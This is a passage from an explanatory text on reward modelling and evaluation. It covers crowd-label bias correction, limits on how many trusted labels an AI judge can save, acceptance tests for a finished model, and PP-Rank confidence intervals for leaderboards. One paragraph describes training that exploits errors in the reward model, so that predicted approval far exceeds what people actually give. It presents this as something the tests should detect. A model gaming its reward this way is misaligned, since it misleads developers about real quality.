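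The trusted labels cause more problems if they come from a few people, because ABC-Align assumes they are independent judgments by the target population. If the same 20 students labeled both halves of a batch, their shared peculiarities would skew both halves in the same direction. The method would count that skew as bias in the crowd, and its results would then match the students' labels more closely. Using different students for each half would reduce the effect of individual quirks, but not of whatever students have in common.

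A corrected loss also doesn't change what the labels measure. If the trusted labels are single choices, even a perfect correction gives a reward model that ranks answers by win rate. The loss can accept a label between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for someone who chose A six times out of eight, but averaging such labels still gives vote share. A developer who wants population-average utility has to use trusted labels that measure how strongly people prefer an answer, with a loss designed for them.

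### Why a cheap judge saves at most half of the trusted labels

Cheap judgments can also lower the cost of testing the finished model, but the savings are limited. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method that fully removes the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Adding more cheap judgments doesn't raise this limit. The proof covers yes-or-no scores, and a slightly weaker version holds for scores on a scale.

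For example, suppose a model and a judge each get 90% of the questions right on a true-or-false quiz, and the judge marks the model's answers by comparing them with its own. If the judge's marks are plentiful, they reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones.

| When the model is wrong, the judge is also wrong | Judge's marks that are correct | Trusted labels saved |
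|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 44% |
| 10% of the time | 90% | 39% |
| 50% of the time | 90% | 20% |

The judge's marks are equally accurate in all three rows, so high agreement with trusted labels doesn't guarantee a large saving. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

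Uncorrected marks can rank the best model last. This happens when several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, because the judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes.

Dorner and colleagues note that their theory also applies to crowdworkers standing in for experts. A hurried website visitor probably judges medical facts less accurately than a current chatbot states them. If so, the correlation of 0.7 in the earlier example is about as high as a developer could hope for, since its square is 0.49.

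Frankel and colleagues point out that ABC-Align avoids the limit by allowing some bias. This can be worthwhile during training, because a later test may still reveal the damage, but an unknown bias in the test itself would defeat the test's purpose.

### An acceptance test for the finished model

For this test, the developer should set aside prompts that are not used in training and recruit a random sample of the target population who took no part in it. These people compare the finished model's answers with those of the model it would replace, without knowing which is which, and judge as carefully as the people in the calibration subset did.

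| Check | Reason to hold the model back |
|---|---|
| Reward model's predictions on held-out pairs | Accuracy well below what people's consistency allows |
| Finished model against the current one | Win rate not clearly above 50% |
| Same comparison within each group | Any group clearly worse off, or too few judgments to tell |
| Same pairs again several days later | Approval fades after people check or use the answers |
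| Reward model's predictions on the finished model's answers | Predicted win rate far above the real one |

Researchers can use repeat judgments to estimate how accurate a reward model can be. In the three-day test described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. If all preferences were equally strong and people didn't remember their choices, each person would pick their favoured answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² is 0.68. A perfect reward model would then predict 80% of choices correctly, or fewer if some preferences were stronger than others. A model with 72% accuracy would therefore be at most 8 percentage points below the maximum.

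The last check is for errors in the reward model that training has exploited. Suppose the reward model predicts that people will choose the finished model's answers 80% of the time, a lead of 1.4 points, but they choose them only 55% of the time, a lead of 0.2. Most of the predicted improvement was error. The reward model could still have passed the first check, because the held-out pairs contained few answers like these. Repeating the comparison on versions of the model saved during training can show when people stopped seeing an improvement.

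Checking each group separately takes many more judgments. An overall test with 785 people would include only 157 from each of five equal groups, so each group's result would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. Even with a true win rate of 55% in every group, the lowest of the five results would average about 50%. The developer therefore needs intervals that hold for all the groups at once, such as a 99% interval for each of the five.

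Suppose the rule is that every group's interval must lie above 45%. If the true win rate is 55% in every group, the test needs about 455 people in each of the five groups, or 2,275 in total, for an 80% chance that all of them pass. The groups should include people with different values as well as different ages or ethnicities, and the developer should choose them before seeing the results.

The test also needs to measure how much the worst-served group loses. A group that prefers the old model 55% of the time may only dislike a change in tone, or it may have lost information as important as the Pell Grant was to the poorer students.

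### Comparing several versions

A developer who tests several versions and releases the winner is likely to overestimate it, for the same reason that training overestimates the top-scoring answer. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, give intervals that hold for all the comparisons together. For each pair of models, the interval is

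difference in scores ± c × standard error

For a single comparison at 95% confidence, c is 1.96. For the ten comparisons among five equally well-measured versions, it rises to about 2.7. The clear comparisons determine a model's possible ranks. If two of ten models are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, it ranks third, fourth or fifth.

Such ranges can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the leading model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

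Their method, PP-Rank, narrows the ranges by adding AI judgments to human votes. Platforms like Arena choose which models to show partly from earlier votes, so PP-Rank divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would show that pair. This keeps frequently shown pairs from counting too much. PP-Rank then applies a PPI correction.

In a simulation with ten models, 10,000 votes and AI judgments on another 30,000 prompts, PP-Rank's intervals were 19% narrower than those from votes alone. The share of runs that correctly identified the best model rose from 52% to 74%. PP-Rank's 90% intervals contained the true differences between models at least 87% of the time. Ordinary PPI, which ignores how the platform picks pairs, did far worse. When pairs were picked by a rule based on the one Arena described in 2025, its intervals contained the true difference for one pair of models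 only 17% of the time.

The votes in the simulation came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, because the data, an extended version of UltraFeedback, contain no human choices between answers. The "population" was therefore a model built on the work of fewer than 20 annotators.

AI judgments can't replace the votes entirely. Sargent and colleagues prove that when people's choices are partly unpredictable, results for a given pair of models lose their usual precision if the chance of showing people that pair shrinks towards zero. A developer who keeps releasing new versions therefore has to keep asking people about them.
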